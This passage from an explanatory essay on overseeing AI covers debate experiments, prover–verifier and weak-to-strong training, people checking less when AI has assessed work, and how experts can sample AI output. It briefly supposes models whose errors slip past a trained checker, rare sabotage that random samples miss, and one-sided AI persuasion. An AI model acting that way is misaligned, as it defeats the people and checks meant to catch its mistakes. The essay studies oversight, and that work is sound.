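Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests word limits could protect judges, as they did in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment.

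The policy questions had no agreed right answers, so the study doesn't show that AI can persuade people of false claims more easily than true ones. In a debate, the judge would also hear from an equally persuasive opponent, but most people who use AI don't have that protection. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The danger is probably greatest in matters of taste, where a persuasive explanation of why a story is brilliant might change how a reader feels about it, and she would have no answer key to check her judgement against later.

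### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier to check. In *prover–verifier training*, a strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, learns to tell which are correct. The prover is sometimes trained to write a correct solution that the verifier will accept, and sometimes a wrong one. The verifier trains on these attempts and gets better at spotting mistakes, so the prover has to write more clearly for the verifier to accept its solutions. Elasky and colleagues note that a 2024 experiment of this kind, by Kirchner and colleagues, aimed to make reasoning legible rather than to make conclusions true. A person still has to read the solution and decide whether it is right.

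Training the verifier requires knowing which solutions are correct, which is easiest for mathematics problems that have an answer key. Nobody could label short stories this way. A prover that had to write stories a small model could easily follow might also stop producing unusual prose, which experts sometimes value more than readability.

Researchers use *weak-to-strong training* to test whether a strong model can learn from a supervisor who makes mistakes. Suppose a beginner labels 1,000 chess positions as winning or losing and gets 200 wrong. If her mistakes are random, a strong model trained on her labels can't predict them, so the easiest pattern for it to learn may be the real difference between winning and losing. It could then judge positions better than she can. But if she always thinks that a player who has given up a queen is losing, the model can learn that mistake too.

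Experiments have shown that a strong model can outperform the weaker model that taught it. Wen and colleagues gave their Claude agents a problem of this kind, but the agents' score depended on correct answers, which may not exist for questions of taste. Researchers could treat experts' verdicts as correct and test whether a model trained on general readers' choices agrees with the experts more than those readers do. This experiment would be useful, but closer agreement would be an improvement only if the experts have better taste than the general readers.

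Because of the same difficulty, researchers test nearly all of these methods on mathematics, code and logic, even though they developed them for harder cases. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team that ran the critique experiment says its long-term interest is in tasks like research proposals, but that if it had started with those, it couldn't have told whether the judge's labels were right. For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest treating a stronger AI judge's labels as correct. This would reveal only the faults that the two judges don't share, a limitation that Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models also had.

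### When people stop checking

All of these methods depend on somebody paying attention, and people tend to pay less attention when an AI has already assessed the work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had recruiters assess job applicants with the help of AI. Those with better AI assessed applicants less accurately than those with worse AI, because they spent less time on each application and more often accepted the AI's choice. The effect came mostly from experienced recruiters, who had the most to add to the AI's assessment. The study is a few years old, but it is one of only a small number on a task that requires judgement.

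*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) similarly found that people checking facts online made less effort when they saw that an AI was confident. Yet they also gave the AI's prediction too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

Even people who check an AI's answers may only become more confident in them. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers researched GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. After looking for evidence online, they grew more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, but this didn't help overall.

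Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter than those that ended in a wrong one. The researchers suspect that people often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That raises scores, but it doesn't catch the model's errors about things that nobody else knows. Harder questions might also lead to longer conversations, so the lengths alone don't prove that people did this.

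Fahn and Li, who study organisations, think that people are rational to check work less closely given how companies reward them, because managers see finished documents but seldom see careful checking. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page report to the Australian government that cited papers that don't exist, which anyone could have discovered by looking them up. People who skip such easy checks are unlikely to spend an afternoon deciding whether a report's argument is sound.

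### Where to spend an expert's time

One way to use scarce human attention is to let AI decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. In the January 2026 version of their fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues found that this was the best policy. Showing people the AI's predictions for the remaining cases added almost nothing.

This is riskier when developers have trained a model against the AI that does the checking, because the model's mistakes may then be the ones the checker confidently accepts. Experts therefore also need to read a random sample of the work the checker approved. If 2% of approved work is bad, an expert who reads 100 pieces has an 87% chance of seeing at least one bad piece. If she notices only half of the faults she sees, her chance of catching at least one is still 63%. But if only one piece in 1,000 is bad, her sample has about a 10% chance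 of containing one, so a sample of this size can find common faults but will usually miss rare sabotage.

Experts who judge the same work should probably give their verdicts separately before discussing it. In Carro and colleagues' study, when groups of people discussed a question after reading a debate, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining people's separate verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, gave 65.3%. On the TASTE benchmark, discussion made researchers agree more, but nobody could tell whether it made them more accurate.

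Confidence can also show where another opinion is needed. People who had read a debate gave the right verdict 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and ask more people about the rest.

It may help to have reviewers write down their own opinion before they see the AI's. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) explains that people rely too heavily on the first suggestion they see, and that this can happen when the suggestion comes from an algorithm. Fahn and Li recommend promoting people who catch subtle errors, and having experts decide what counts as good work before anyone produces it. Experts can set such standards fairly well for software by writing tests and specifications. An editor can tell an AI what kind of stories she wants, but she will often recognise a good one only when she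 reads it.

Suppose a reader receives 10,000 AI-written stories and has time for only 100. She can have a program reject those of the wrong length and a model reject those that make no sense, then read some of what remains. The model may also reject a strange story that she would have loved. If she reads only the stories it approves, she will never find out, so she should also read a random sample of the rejected ones.
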